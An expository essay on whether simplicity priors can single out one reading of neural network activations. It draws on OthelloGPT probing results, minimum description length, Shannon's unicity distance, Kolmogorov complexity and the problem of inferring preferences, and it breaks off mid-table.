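# How far natural assumptions about encodings narrow the reading of neural network representations

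## Activations, encodings and priors

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Training sets the network's weights, the stored numbers that determine how each layer transforms the list it receives. The list a layer produces for a given input is called an activation. Nobody chooses in advance what the numbers in an activation stand for, and interpretability is the field that tries to work this out. Researchers look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents. To find them, they must assume something about how the numbers encode information, usually that the encoding is simple or, in some looser sense, natural. Researchers have not settled whether this assumption leaves one possible reading of a network or a great many. Work on the question draws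 as much on statistics and the philosophy of computation as on experiments with networks.

### Activations and codes

One example is OthelloGPT, a small model that *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, to predict which moves are legal next. For every move in a game, each of its layers produces 512 numbers. Do these numbers represent the board, even though the training data never described one?

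Saying that an activation represents the board can mean two things, and in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) criticize the literature for conflating them. The first, formation, means that someone can recover the board from the activation to within a stated error. The second, use, means that later layers rely on that information to compute the output. Experimenters test for use by altering the activation and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

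A code is a rule that turns a piece of information into activations, and a decoder is a function that turns activations back into the information. A reading is a claim about what given activations represent. Every reading assumes a code, because many different rules could have produced the same list of 512 numbers.

OthelloGPT shows how much the assumption matters. The 2022 experimenters tried to recover whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear decoders, which only take weighted sums of the activations, did poorly, while decoders with an extra nonlinear layer did well. This suggested that the network encoded the board nonlinearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used linear decoders on the same network to recover whether each square held a disc of the player to move ("mine"), a disc of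 the opponent ("yours"), or nothing. These decoders were over 99% accurate, whereas linear decoders for colour had reached about 75%, against 62% for guessing the most likely colour. The two sets of variables differ only by whose turn it is, since black discs are "mine" at odd moves and "yours" at even ones, so the apparent nonlinearity came from translating between players and colours.

The players reading also passes the test for use. When Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations to flip a disc, the network's predicted moves averaged 0.10 errors against the altered board, compared with 2.72 when they left the activations alone. But edits based on the older nonlinear decoder had done almost as well, at 0.12. The interventions confirmed that the network uses the board but gave little help in choosing between the two codes, so the case for the newer reading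 rests mostly on its simplicity.

Most of the field starts by assuming linear codes, in which each feature is a direction in the space of activations. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, build in this assumption. But Lee and colleagues also collect findings in which days of the week lie around a circle, numbers lie along a spiral, and a recurrent network stores positions in a sequence in concentric shells. They find that a large share of the papers that cite linearity use it to justify a method without testing it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), likewise describes the field's core hypotheses about encoding as unproven.

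Allowing every possible decoder would avoid the commitment, but *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) points out that an arbitrarily flexible decoder may succeed through its own power, whatever the activations contain. Restricting decoders to linear ones does not entirely remove this problem. According to *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), a linear decoder can recover almost any smooth target from enough features, even random ones.

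### Layout, variables and reference

The question "What does this activation represent?" combines several questions, and a preference for simple codes helps answer some of them more than others.

Layout concerns which numbers belong together, and in what order. Working out the unit size, order and dimensions of a file of unknown type from the data alone is called format inference. In a network, the outer layout is known (512 numbers per move at each of eight layers), but researchers still have to work out which of those numbers belong together. For example, a circle of weekdays needs at least two dimensions, and a researcher who reads the dimensions one at a time will miss the circle.

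The variables are the quantities that the activations represent once the layout is fixed. For OthelloGPT, the variables could describe each disc as black or white, or as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player whose turn it is.

Reference concerns what those variables stand for in the world. OthelloGPT received only strings of moves, so its "board" variables could be about discs on a board or about a regularity in strings. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, discuss an old puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever a person sees a dog, and also when the person sees a horse in bad light. The state could mean "dog", in which case its response to the horse is a mistake, or it could mean "dog or horse in bad light", in which case there is no mistake. The correlations are the same on both accounts, so Landau and Keren look for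 the answer in the state's function, meaning what the rest of the system does with it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that two models can have similar internal geometries while responding to different properties of the input.

A prior over codes is mainly useful for narrowing down layout and variables. It narrows down reference far less, because the same rule for turning a variable into numbers can encode "dog" or "dog or horse in bad light".

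Philosophers' term for part of this subject is "format". In *The Formats of Cognitive Representation*, Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo distinguish a representation's content (what it is about), its vehicle (the physical state that carries the content) and its format (roughly, the shape the representation takes). A map and a list of sentences, for example, can describe the same town in different formats. Some philosophers define format by the kind of content, others by properties of the vehicle, and others by the function that maps vehicles to contents, which is closest to a code as defined above. Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo prefer to define format by what a system can compute with its vehicles, that is, by the values each vehicle can take and how a change in one constrains the others. One of their examples is female baboons, which keep track of a social hierarchy both within and between families.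 If a baboon stored each dominance relation as a separate sentence, one change of rank would require dozens of updates, whereas in something like a family tree, moving one individual would change all its relations at once.

A network may use more than one format. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that language models carry some content in directions and some in the distances between activations, which their attention mechanism (the part that compares positions in a text) can use. If so, a prior that allows only one code for a whole network excludes the encoding these models use.

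### Simplicity as a prior

A prior over codes is a set of weights that a researcher gives to the possible codes before looking at the data, usually with more weight on simpler ones. Bayes' theorem says how to combine it with the evidence:

P(code | data) ∝ P(code) × P(data | code)

The left side is the probability of the code given the observed activations. The right side is the code's prior probability multiplied by its likelihood, which is the probability of those activations under the code. We can compare two codes by dividing one's product by the other's, which cancels the constant of proportionality.

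Simplicity can enter through either factor. MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, illustrates this with the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11, which fits both "add 4 each time" and a cubic formula with fractional coefficients. The arithmetic family has only two whole numbers to set, the first term and the step. If each can lie anywhere from −50 to 50, the family gives the observed sequence a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The cubic family has a first term and three fractions to set, and it spreads its probability over so many possible sequences that this one receives about 2.5 in a trillion. MacKay gives the two families equal prior probability, so the difference in these probabilities alone makes the odds about forty million to one for the simpler rule.

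The same calculation has a form in bits. An event of probability P needs a message of L = −log₂ P bits in the best possible code for messages, so that P = 2^(−L). Putting this into Bayes' theorem turns the product into a sum:

L(code) + L(data | code)

The first term is the number of bits needed to state the code, and the second is the number needed to state the data with the code's help. Their sum is the description length. The code with the shortest description length also has the highest probability given the data, provided that the message lengths and the probabilities match. Choosing this code is called the minimum description length (MDL) principle. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* explains the principle by linking regularity to compression. For example, a 10,000-bit string that repeats 0001 can be compressed to a one-line program, whereas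 a record of 10,000 coin tosses almost certainly can't be compressed at all. A more elaborate code is justified only if every extra bit needed to state it shortens the description of the data by at least one bit. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) describes this trade-off as a complexity penalty.

For OthelloGPT, such a message would begin with the rule for computing activations from boards. Then, for each move, it would contain the board (64 squares with three possible contents, so at most 102 bits) and a correction for the rule's errors in the 512 activations. Activations are real numbers, so sender and receiver must agree on a precision. If the precision is fine enough, the choice adds the same constant to every message's total length and doesn't affect comparisons.

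Differences in bits convert directly into odds. If code A has total length L_A and code B has total length L_B, then

P(A | data) / P(B | data) = 2^(−L_A) / 2^(−L_B) = 2^(L_B − L_A)

A lead of k bits therefore means odds of 2^k to 1. Suppose A takes 230 bits to state and leaves 8,960 bits of data, while B takes 200 and leaves 9,000. A is more complicated, but its total is 9,190 bits against B's 9,200, and that ten-bit lead makes it about a thousand times more probable. A lead of twenty bits would mean odds of about a million to one, and MacKay's odds of forty million to one correspond to about 25 bits. These odds compare only the codes on the list, so we can't infer from a huge lead whether there is a better code that nobody has thought of.

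### A tie that simplicity cannot break

A lead of zero bits means even odds, and a very simple system can produce one. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021) give the smallest example in *The indeterminacy of computation*. They describe an electrical gate with two inputs and one output, where every voltage is either low (0.2–0.7 volts) or high (1.0–1.5 volts). The output is high only when both inputs are high.

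| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

With high as 1, the gate computes AND, because the output is 1 only if both inputs are 1. With high as 0, it computes OR, because the output is 1 if at least one input is 1. Both readings predict every voltage equally well, so P(data | code) is the same for both. Each consists of one labelling and one elementary logical function, so L(code) is also the same, at least in a description language that treats 0 and 1 alike. A simplicity prior based on such a language therefore can't separate the two readings, and more measurements of the gate would not change their relative odds. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this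 non-identifiability and distinguishes it from estimation error, which comes from noise and limited samples, and from misspecification, where even the best available explanation fits badly.

Fresco and colleagues show that logical functions with more inputs are less likely to escape this ambiguity. A function escapes it only if swapping all its 0s and 1s gives the same function back, as happens with NOT. A quarter of the functions with two inputs have this property, but only one in 65,536 of those with five. The ambiguity also arises in devices that don't use two voltage levels. For example, a box that adds its two inputs can be read as multiplying if the numbers are taken to be logarithms. A prior that penalises an encoding by a few bits for mentioning logarithms would favour addition, but it is hard to see why that penalty should count as evidence about the box.

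In trained networks, equally good readings can differ in more than their choice of labels. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) searched small networks trained to compute the logical function XOR (true when exactly one input is true). It found many sub-networks that each computed XOR perfectly, and several valid ways of matching neurons to logic gates within a single sub-network.

If anything settles which logical function a gate computes, it usually lies outside the gate. *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, part of an exchange between philosophers, discusses a device wired to two sensors and a movable arm. People call the device an OR gate if the arm moves when either sensor is stimulated, and an AND gate if it moves only when both are. Researchers have to collect this evidence from the device's surroundings.

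### Three strengths of "well posed"

A problem is well posed when the data and the stated assumptions fix its answer, but the gate shows that "fix" needs a precise meaning. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) gave it one for the related problem of inferring an agent's reward function (the numerical score it tries to maximise) from data such as its behaviour. Different reward functions can produce identical behaviour, so even infinite data may not single one out. Skalse and colleagues list the transformations of the reward that leave the data unchanged, and say that the data determine the reward "up to" those transformations. They then ask whether this ambiguity matters. If f(R) is the data that a reward R would produce and g(R) is what the user wants to compute from R, the ambiguity is harmless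 as long as any two rewards with the same f also have the same g.

The same reasoning carries over to codes and yields a scale with three strengths. Reading a set of activations is:

- strictly well posed if exactly one reading survives the data and the prior;
- well posed up to relabelling if the survivors differ only by a named set of harmless changes, such as swapping the names of two variables, flipping a sign or changing the units;
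- well posed for a purpose if a few readings survive that may differ in substance but agree on every prediction of interest.

Deciding whether a rival "survives" requires a threshold, which can be set in bits. A rival that trails by 20 bits has odds of about a million to one against it, and most people would drop it.

How well posed the problem is for the gate depends on what someone wants to know. The gate's two readings agree on every voltage, so if the purpose is to predict voltages, the problem is well posed for that purpose. If an engineer swaps 0 and 1 throughout an entire machine, including its inputs and outputs, only names change, and the problem is well posed up to relabelling. If the question is whether this gate, taken alone, computes AND or OR, the problem is not well posed in any of the three senses. "One or the other" is a true answer and predicts just as well, but as Fresco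 and colleagues observe, it is less informative than either reading alone, and stopping there would end the inquiry too soon.

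## How much data a prior needs to single out a code

No amount of measurement can rule out either of the AND/OR gate's two readings. More often, rival readings predict slightly different data, so we can ask how much data it takes to separate them. The same question arises in cryptography, where someone who intercepts an enciphered message may know the sender's language and the type of cipher, but not the key. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Shannon worked out how much text the interceptor needs before only one key remains plausible.

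### Unicity distance

Shannon treats a cipher as a set of reversible rules, one for each key, that turn messages into ciphertext. The interceptor starts with a prior probability for every key and every message, and updates both with Bayes' theorem. One of Shannon's examples is a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by the same number of places and so has only 26 keys. The message begins CREAS, from the middle of "increases". After one letter, the right shift has a probability of about 3%, the frequency of C in English. After three letters its probability is 11%, still lower than that of three wrong shifts, which give PER, LAN and TIV, because those strings are more common in English than CRE. After four letters it is 37%, against 63% for the shift that gives PERN. The fifth letter rules out that shift, because English text is very unlikely to contain PERNF, and leaves only the one that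 gives CREAS.

The general formula depends on redundancy, written D, which is the number of bits per letter by which real text falls short of random text. If all 26 letters were equally likely and independent, each would carry log₂ 26 = 4.7 bits. Long passages of English carry about 1.5 bits per letter, so D is about 3.2. It follows that a random string of N letters has a chance of roughly 2^(−DN) of reading as English. Shannon assumes that a wrong key turns the ciphertext into what is in effect a random string. The expected number of wrong keys that still produce sensible English is then about

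2^H(K) × 2^(−DN) = 2^(H(K) − DN)

where H(K) is the uncertainty about the key in bits. If all keys are equally likely, H(K) is the base-2 logarithm of their number. The exponent falls to zero when N reaches the value that Shannon calls the unicity distance:

U = H(K) / D

Past this point, each further letter of English divides the expected number of false solutions by 2^3.2, or about nine.

A letter-substitution cipher, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, has 26! keys (about 4 × 10²⁶), so its key entropy H(K) is about 88 bits. Dividing this by English's redundancy of 3.2 bits per letter gives about 28 letters. Shannon reports that there is nearly always only one solution with 30 letters, and that it is usually easy to find several with 20.

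The close match is partly luck, because two errors roughly cancel. A passage of 28 letters is too short to show all the long-range regularities behind the figure of 3.2 bits. Shannon counted only patterns that extend over about eight letters, which gave 0.7 decimal digits, or 2.3 bits. With that value, the formula gives 38 letters. But a short passage also uses only part of the key. Twenty-seven letters of English typically include about 14 different ones, whose substitutes account for only about 60 of the 88 bits. Dividing 60 by 2.3 gives 26, close to the 27 that Shannon read off a curve with this correction built in. The simple formula gives the right order of magnitude but isn't reliable to the exact letter.

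### From keys to codes

For a network, the key corresponds to the code, the message to the variables the network represents, and the ciphertext to the activations. H(K) is then the researcher's uncertainty about the code before looking at any activations, and D is the redundancy of the variables, meaning how far from random the researcher expects them to be. The researcher needs less data if the prior is concentrated on a few codes, which lowers H(K), or if the variables have more structure, which raises D.

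Suppose a researcher has extracted 64 three-valued variables from OthelloGPT, one for each square of the board, but does not know which variable belongs to which square. There are 64! ways to match them, so H(K) is 296 bits. Othello positions have plenty of structure, since discs spread outwards from the four central squares and the edges fill late. If each position came from a different game and supplied five bits of such structure, about 60 positions would settle most of the matching. If the researcher were already sure that the variables ran row by row or column by column from some corner, only eight orders would be possible, so H(K) would be three bits and one position might be enough.

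Shannon counts uncertainty about the type of cipher as part of the key. Here, likewise, H(K) has to cover whether the code is linear, how many dimensions each variable takes up, and anything else the researcher would have been willing to vary. Someone who tries one family of decoders after another until the output makes sense has searched a larger space than the final decoder's family. Shannon had a similar worry about the ciphers that enthusiasts claimed to find in Shakespeare. A proposed key is trustworthy if it makes sense of far more text than the unicity distance, but if the text is about that long or shorter, the analyst may have read the solution into it.

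The priors don't have to be accurate. Because H(K) is logarithmic, giving the true key a thousand times too little probability adds ten bits to the information needed, or about three more letters of English. Shannon concludes that only extreme errors in the priors matter in practice, but makes an exception for an intercepted message between Martian invaders, where the probabilities would be too uncertain to mean anything. Network activations lie somewhere between ordinary English and the Martian message. Researchers know what data the network trained on, but D depends on the statistics of the variables the network uses, which they are still trying to find out.

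### Ties that survive any amount of data

If D is zero, the unicity distance is infinite. Shannon's smallest case is a text of 0s and 1s under a cipher that either leaves every symbol alone or swaps them all. When two thirds of the original symbols are 1s, each symbol adds, on average, a third of a bit of evidence for the correct reading over the swapped one, so reaching 20 bits takes about 60 symbols. When seven eighths are 1s, each symbol adds an average of 2.1 bits, and ten symbols are enough. When exactly half are 1s and the symbols are independent, no amount of text helps distinguish the two readings.

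Enciphering a message with one key and deciphering the result with another shuffles the set of possible messages. Shannon also proves that the interceptor's uncertainty about the key always stays at its starting value if and only if every such shuffle leaves the probabilities of messages unchanged. A sender can approach this condition by compressing the message before enciphering it, since compression removes redundancy. Shannon estimates that just deleting the vowels makes the unicity distance three or four times longer. A network that stored its variables in a similarly compressed form would be harder to read for the same reason.

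Often the condition holds for only some keys, and the data narrow the candidates to a small group but cannot distinguish between those that remain. Othello is an example if players choose legal moves at random. Rotating the board by a half-turn or reflecting it in either diagonal leaves the starting position unchanged, including the colours, so each of these symmetries turns any game into another game with the same probability. However many positions the researcher collects, the correct matching of variables to squares remains tied with three transformed copies, so the data can remove at most 294 of the 296 bits of uncertainty. A preference for simple layouts does not break the tie, because all four layouts are equally simple.

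This matching is well posed up to relabelling by the symmetries just named. Outside knowledge of where the first disc went in one game is enough to identify the correct labelling, because Othello has four legal first moves and each symmetry sends a given one to a different square. Researchers who study OthelloGPT have this knowledge, since they know which square each move in the input refers to.

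Programs that translate between two collections of images without matched pairs run into the same difficulty. They learn a function that makes the translated images statistically indistinguishable from the target collection. Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*, prove that, for one widely used method, combining any exact solution with a symmetry of the data gives another exact solution, and that every exact solution arises in this way. They warn that such hidden symmetries can make the result useless. Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, illustrate the problem with a bell curve, which looks the same after reflection about its mean. If handwritten digits followed such a curve, a program could match the target distribution perfectly while turning a 4 into a 3. They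 add that earlier work found symmetries of this kind in all continuous distributions, under mild conditions. This matters for interpretability because activations are continuous too. (Rotations of hidden variables are the best-known example.)

But most of these symmetries are complicated, so a preference for simplicity can rule them out. Galanti, Wolf and Benaim (2017), in *The Role of Minimal Complexity Functions in Unsupervised Learning of Semantic Mappings*, measure a mapping's complexity by how deep a network it requires. They argue that we can reasonably expect the least complex mapping between two collections to be unique, and that it is the one that preserves meaning. Their argument works well against a rival that adds an elaborate shuffle to the correct mapping, but less well against one that adds a plain reflection, because a reflection adds almost no complexity.

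Shrestha and colleagues use a more specific prior and a little outside evidence. They assume that each source coordinate affects only some target coordinates, in a pattern that distinguishes it from the other source coordinates. If they then prefer the sparsest mapping, the remaining candidates differ only by reordering the coordinates and transforming each one separately. Matching the two distributions reduces these candidates to a finite number, and one correctly matched pair drawn at random eliminates all the wrong ones with probability one. With noisy data and images of 128 by 128 pixels, they find that up to ten pairs usually give sensible results.

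### The choice of description language

When two readings fit the data equally well, a preference for simplicity favors the one with the shorter description by a fixed number of bits, and more data won't increase that margin. The margin depends on the language we write the descriptions in, and the other reading may be shorter in another language.

Kolmogorov complexity is the standard way to make this precise. The complexity of a string s on a computer U, written K_U(s), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U output s. The computer has to be universal, which means that it can imitate any other computer if it first receives a suitable interpreter. Let K_U(V) be the length of the shortest interpreter that makes U behave like another universal computer V. Placing this interpreter in front of V's shortest program for s gives a program for s that runs on U, so

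K_U(s) ≤ K_U(V) + K_V(s)

The same inequality holds with U and V exchanged. Together, the two inequalities make up the invariance theorem: the complexities of a string on two universal computers differ by at most a constant that does not depend on the string.

For two codes A and B, the theorem implies that changing the language can shift A's lead over B by at most c = K_U(V) + K_V(U) bits. Suppose c is 2,000 bits and A predicts the data better than B by half a bit per activation. Even if the new language puts B 2,000 bits ahead at the start, A catches up after 4,000 activations and then stays ahead. But if A and B predict every activation equally well, the lead never changes, and two researchers who use different languages can keep disagreeing however much data they collect.

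The constant can be very large. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller compares an ordinary universal computer with an altered one, using a string s of a million coin tosses. The altered computer outputs s when its input is the single bit 0. When the input begins with 1, it drops that bit and runs the rest as the ordinary computer would. Both computers meet the definition of a universal computer. If we feed random bits to each, the ordinary one produces s with a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000), and the altered one does so more than half the time.

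### Müller's search for a natural computer

Müller noticed that the altered computer needs one extra bit to imitate the ordinary one, while the ordinary one needs about a million bits to imitate the altered one. Perhaps unnatural computers are generally hard to imitate. If so, we could let universal computers imitate each other at random and measure how much time the process spends on each one.

Müller's construction is a random walk through all universal computers. At each step, the current computer receives a random bit, and fixing that bit as its first input gives the next computer. (If only one of the two bits leads to another universal computer, the walk takes that one.) If the walk eventually spent a fixed share of its time at each computer, regardless of where it started, those shares would be a prior over computers that depended on no particular computer. Averaging over the computers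 with these shares as weights would also give machine-independent probabilities for strings.

Müller proved that no such pattern exists by constructing an endless chain of universal computers M₁, M₂, M₃, …, in which a random input of i bits leads from Mᵢ to Mᵢ₊₁ with probability 1 − 2^(−i). These probabilities approach one so fast that a walk starting at M₁ has at least a 28% chance of following the chain forever, so the walk drifts away without ever settling.

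A second proof shows more clearly why this fails. If we rename the outputs of every universal computer by any computable rule, such as swapping all 0s and 1s, we get back the same set of computers, with the same pattern of imitation. A stable pattern would therefore have to give a string the same probability as all its renamed versions. Each string has infinitely many renamed versions, so their equal probabilities would add up to more than one unless they were all zero.

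Some smaller sets of computers do have stable patterns, and Müller constructs one. But renaming the computers' outputs can produce a different set with an equally stable pattern, and Müller's method gives no reason to call either set the natural one. In Müller's physical example, a box of gas, we could record the gas's state with positions first, with velocities first, or in another data format. These formats are renamings of one another, and the same gas can have a different complexity in each.

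The theorem rules out Müller's own way of removing the constant. Müller also argues, without proving it, that every other attempt must fail because it will face the same freedom to rename. This argument assumes that a prior should not treat some renamings as more natural than others. Someone who thinks that physics or the network itself favours certain formats can reject that assumption. In practice, most theorists accept the arbitrariness. *Law without law* (2017), a later paper by Müller, for example, picks an arbitrary universal machine and defines its quantities relative to it.

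### Grue, and the appeal to physics

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same difficulty for ordinary predicates in 1955. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and first observed before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not observed by then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they make different predictions about emeralds first observed after that date.

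Whether "grue" is more complicated than "green" depends on which words we start with. If we start with "green" and "blue", the definition of "grue" has to mention a date. Goodman introduced a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if observed before the date and green otherwise. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as grue if observed before the date and bleen otherwise, so for that speaker the definition of "green" has to mention a date.

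OthelloGPT's board can be read in terms of colours or players, and neither pair of terms is simpler in itself, because defining either pair by the other requires the move number. Linear decoders separate the two readings only because they can't easily switch the sign of a variable from one move to the next. In a description language that included this switch as a basic operation, the older reading would take hardly longer to describe than the newer one.

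If two readings of a network diverge on some unusual input, interpretability researchers can run the network on that input today, whereas someone deciding whether emeralds are green or "grue" has to wait for the date when the two predictions diverge. Readings that diverge only on inputs nobody thinks to test remain equally supported by the data.

dxu, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, is more optimistic in *All of dxu's Comments + Replies*. The discussion was about whether any system can count as pursuing a goal if we describe its goal in a strange enough language. dxu accepts that the constant in the invariance theorem has no upper limit in principle, but argues that physics limits it in practice, since no physical system could implement some of the encoding schemes. dxu expects "virtually all" of the remaining schemes to "behave identically" in the lengths they give to natural and unnatural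 goals.

By the invariance theorem, a new language can shorten a description by N bits only if its interpreter takes at least N bits to write in the old language. So a goal or a reading that takes more bits to state than the universe can store will stay long in every language anyone could build.

A computer can be very unnatural and still fall well below that limit. Müller's altered computer needs to store only a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, and would be easy to build. Building a string of 40 coin tosses into a chip in the same way is enough to change the odds by a factor of about a trillion. In a reply to dxu, keith_wynroe similarly objected that a limit on the difference in length still allows very different priors. The rival readings that matter in interpretability, such as "mine" and "black", are often only a few bits apart, and physical limits are irrelevant to differences that small.

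Saying that "virtually all" buildable schemes agree also requires some way of weighting the schemes. Müller looked for a weighting of computers that doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice and failed to find one, and dxu offers no count or measurement to use instead. The argument does rule out astronomically long descriptions, but it doesn't help choose between candidates whose descriptions are similar in length.

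It may be more promising to take the language from the network under study. The layers that receive an activation mainly compute weighted sums and a few simple nonlinear functions, so we could count a code as short if those layers can use it in few steps. Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo similarly define a representation's format by what the system can compute with it. Choosing the language this way would make it depend on facts about the network, though someone would still have to decide how much each operation adds to a code's length.

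### A theory of translation without a dictionary

Shannon's interceptor knows the message's language very well. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) studies the harder case of translating a language with no dictionary, no matched examples and little shared subject matter. Its motivating example is the sperm whale. The paper defines the correct translator as the one that would agree with a hypothetical mermaid fluent in both English and whale.

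Their main framework assumes that different source texts always have different translations and that the correct translator belongs to a known, finite family Θ. It also assumes a broad prior over English texts, which in practice might come from a language model. The prior measures how plausible each text is and gives every correct translation a nonzero probability. The learner collects m source texts and chooses the translator in Θ that makes their translations most probable under this prior.

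How often will the chosen translator be wrong? Goldwasser and colleagues answer this for two simplified models of language. In the first, some texts are nonsense in any language, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". A random fraction α of all possible texts is missing from both the prior and the correct translations. A mistranslated text has a chance α of landing on nonsense, which exposes the translator. A translator that is wrong on a fraction ε of the m texts therefore escapes with a probability of roughly e^(−αεm). With |Θ| translators in the family, we expect fewer than one bad translator to escape once ε exceeds ln|Θ| / (αm). The full theorem has the same form:

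error = O( log|Θ| / (α · min(m, |T|)) )

Here |T| is the number of texts in the source language before the nonsense is removed, and O(…) means "at most a constant multiple of". Apart from the cap at |T|, this closely resembles Shannon's formula. The term log|Θ| is the description length of a translator and corresponds to H(K), while α corresponds to the redundancy in each text. Ignoring the constant, a translator that takes 1,000 bits to describe, with α at 0.1 and 100,000 texts, would be wrong about 7% of the time. The constants in the theorem make the actual guarantee several times weaker. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound by constructing families of translators for which no method can beat this rate by more than a constant factor.

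Because of the cap, some error can remain even with unlimited data. Once the learner has seen every text in the source language, there are no new texts that a bad translator could turn into nonsense, so no more bad translators can be ruled out that way. This permanent error is smaller for a language with more texts.

The second model gives language more structure. Each sentence states a relation between two things, such as which animal eats which, and a translator must translate each word the same way everywhere. One example uses three Welsh sentences and four English ones. *Siarc* occurs twice in one Welsh sentence, and only "sharks" occurs twice in an English one, so *siarc* probably means shark. *Eog* is the only other animal that appears with *siarc*, which suggests salmon, and *bennog* then has to be herring. For a source language with r words and a target language with n, the error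 is at most

O( log n / (α²d) + (1/α) · √(r log n / m) )

where d is the average number of relations per word and α is now the degree to which the two languages agree about which relations hold. The second term shrinks as the sample grows. The first does not, because some groups of words may stand in the same pattern of relations and so remain interchangeable. It shrinks only when there are more relations per word or closer agreement. Goldwasser and colleagues ran small simulations, with up to ten words in the target language, and found that richer source languages were indeed easier to translate.

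In both models, it helps if the translator is simple, the language is rich and the two sides have much in common. Some networks may meet similar conditions. Goldwasser and colleagues observe that translation programs need far fewer parameters than language models, since translation doesn't require knowing, for example, that calves nurse from their mothers. Similarly, the rule for encoding a board in 512 numbers could be much shorter than a description of everything that happens in Othello.

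But the models largely leave out the main obstacle, symmetry. One scatters nonsense at random and the other draws relations at random, and large random structures rarely have symmetries, so exact ties are rare by construction. Othello with random moves has symmetries, and so do many of the continuous distributions that activations might follow. The assumption that the correct translator belongs to the family is also a strong one for networks, which may use variables that no human vocabulary covers. For whales, Goldwasser and colleagues let the mermaid fall back on "something about echolocation".

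Fluent output doesn't guarantee success either. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that millions of fluent, mutually consistent translations would be encouraging, but they also describe two speakers who talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural.

### When the answer exists but nobody can find it

Unicity distance assumes an interceptor with unlimited time. Goldwasser and colleagues also leave computing time out of their bounds, and they note that finding the best translator can be intractable in the worst case. By Shannon's formula, 80 letters of encrypted English are enough to determine a 256-bit key, but for a good modern cipher no published method can find that key from the ciphertext.

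Trying every key to a letter-substitution cipher would take trillions of years at a million keys per second. People still solve these ciphers with a pencil, because they can test part of a key without knowing the rest. For example, they can check a guess about one letter against how often it appears and which letters appear next to it. Shannon calculates that counting letter frequencies in a text of 200 letters removes about 12 of the 26 or so decimal digits of uncertainty about the key. If every test could split the remaining keys into two equally likely halves, 88 tests would be enough. Just past the unicity distance, there is only one solution, but finding it takes a great deal of work. The amount of work falls quickly as more text becomes available.

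Shannon advised cipher designers to make each small piece of ciphertext depend on much of the key in a complicated way, so that the key can't be solved one part at a time. A network's code could in principle lie anywhere between one that can be solved in parts and one that can't. If each feature has its own direction, a researcher can find and check one feature without understanding the others. If every number depended on every variable in a tangled way, the activations might determine the code completely and still be as unreadable as a good cipher.

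Searching for the shortest possible description runs into a stricter limit, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string. If one could, we could write a short program that goes through all strings in order and outputs the first with a complexity above a billion bits. That program would be far shorter than a billion bits, but by definition no program that short can output the string, which is a contradiction. We can still run all programs in parallel and keep the shortest one that has produced the string so far. This search eventually reaches the true minimum, but in general we can't tell when it has, since a shorter program may still be running.

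Computable substitutes provide only part of the reassurance that the invariance theorem offered. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that every computable prior gives zero probability to some sequence that a simple mechanical procedure generates. At each step, the procedure computes which bit the prior makes more probable and writes down the other. Two computable priors can rule out different sequences in this way, and more data is then not guaranteed to bring them into agreement.

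Researchers avoid most of these problems by searching only a restricted family of codes, such as linear decoders, where standard methods quickly find a good fit. However, the best code in that family may not be the best code overall.

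## When the simplest reading is the wrong one

Even if a search found the shortest description of a system, that description could be the wrong answer to the question that prompted the search. The best-known example comes from attempts to infer people's preferences from their behavior.

### Splitting behaviour into goals and planning

People make systematic mistakes, but most methods for inferring a reward function assume that they act rationally apart from random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether an observer could work out both the mistakes and the preferences from behaviour alone by favouring simple explanations.

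They model a person as a reward function R, which scores every action in every situation, and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour, mistakes included. The person's behaviour, π, is what the person would do in every possible situation. A pair (p, R) fits if p(R) = π. The observer already knows all of π, so further watching would add no information.

Without a prior, behaviour places no limit on R at all, because for any R there is a planner that ignores it and outputs π. The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest pair. Consider someone who takes cake when offered cake or fruit now, but orders fruit when choosing for next week. At least five readings fit:

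| Reading | Reward | Planner | What a helper maximising this reward would serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 1 for fruit, 0 for cake | Adds 2 to the score of cake if it is available now, then picks the highest score | Fruit both times |
| Fully rational | 1 for cake now and for fruit next week, otherwise 0 | Picks the highest reward | Cake now, fruit next week |
| Anti-rational | −1 for cake now and for fruit next week, otherwise 0 | Picks the lowest reward | Fruit now, cake next week |
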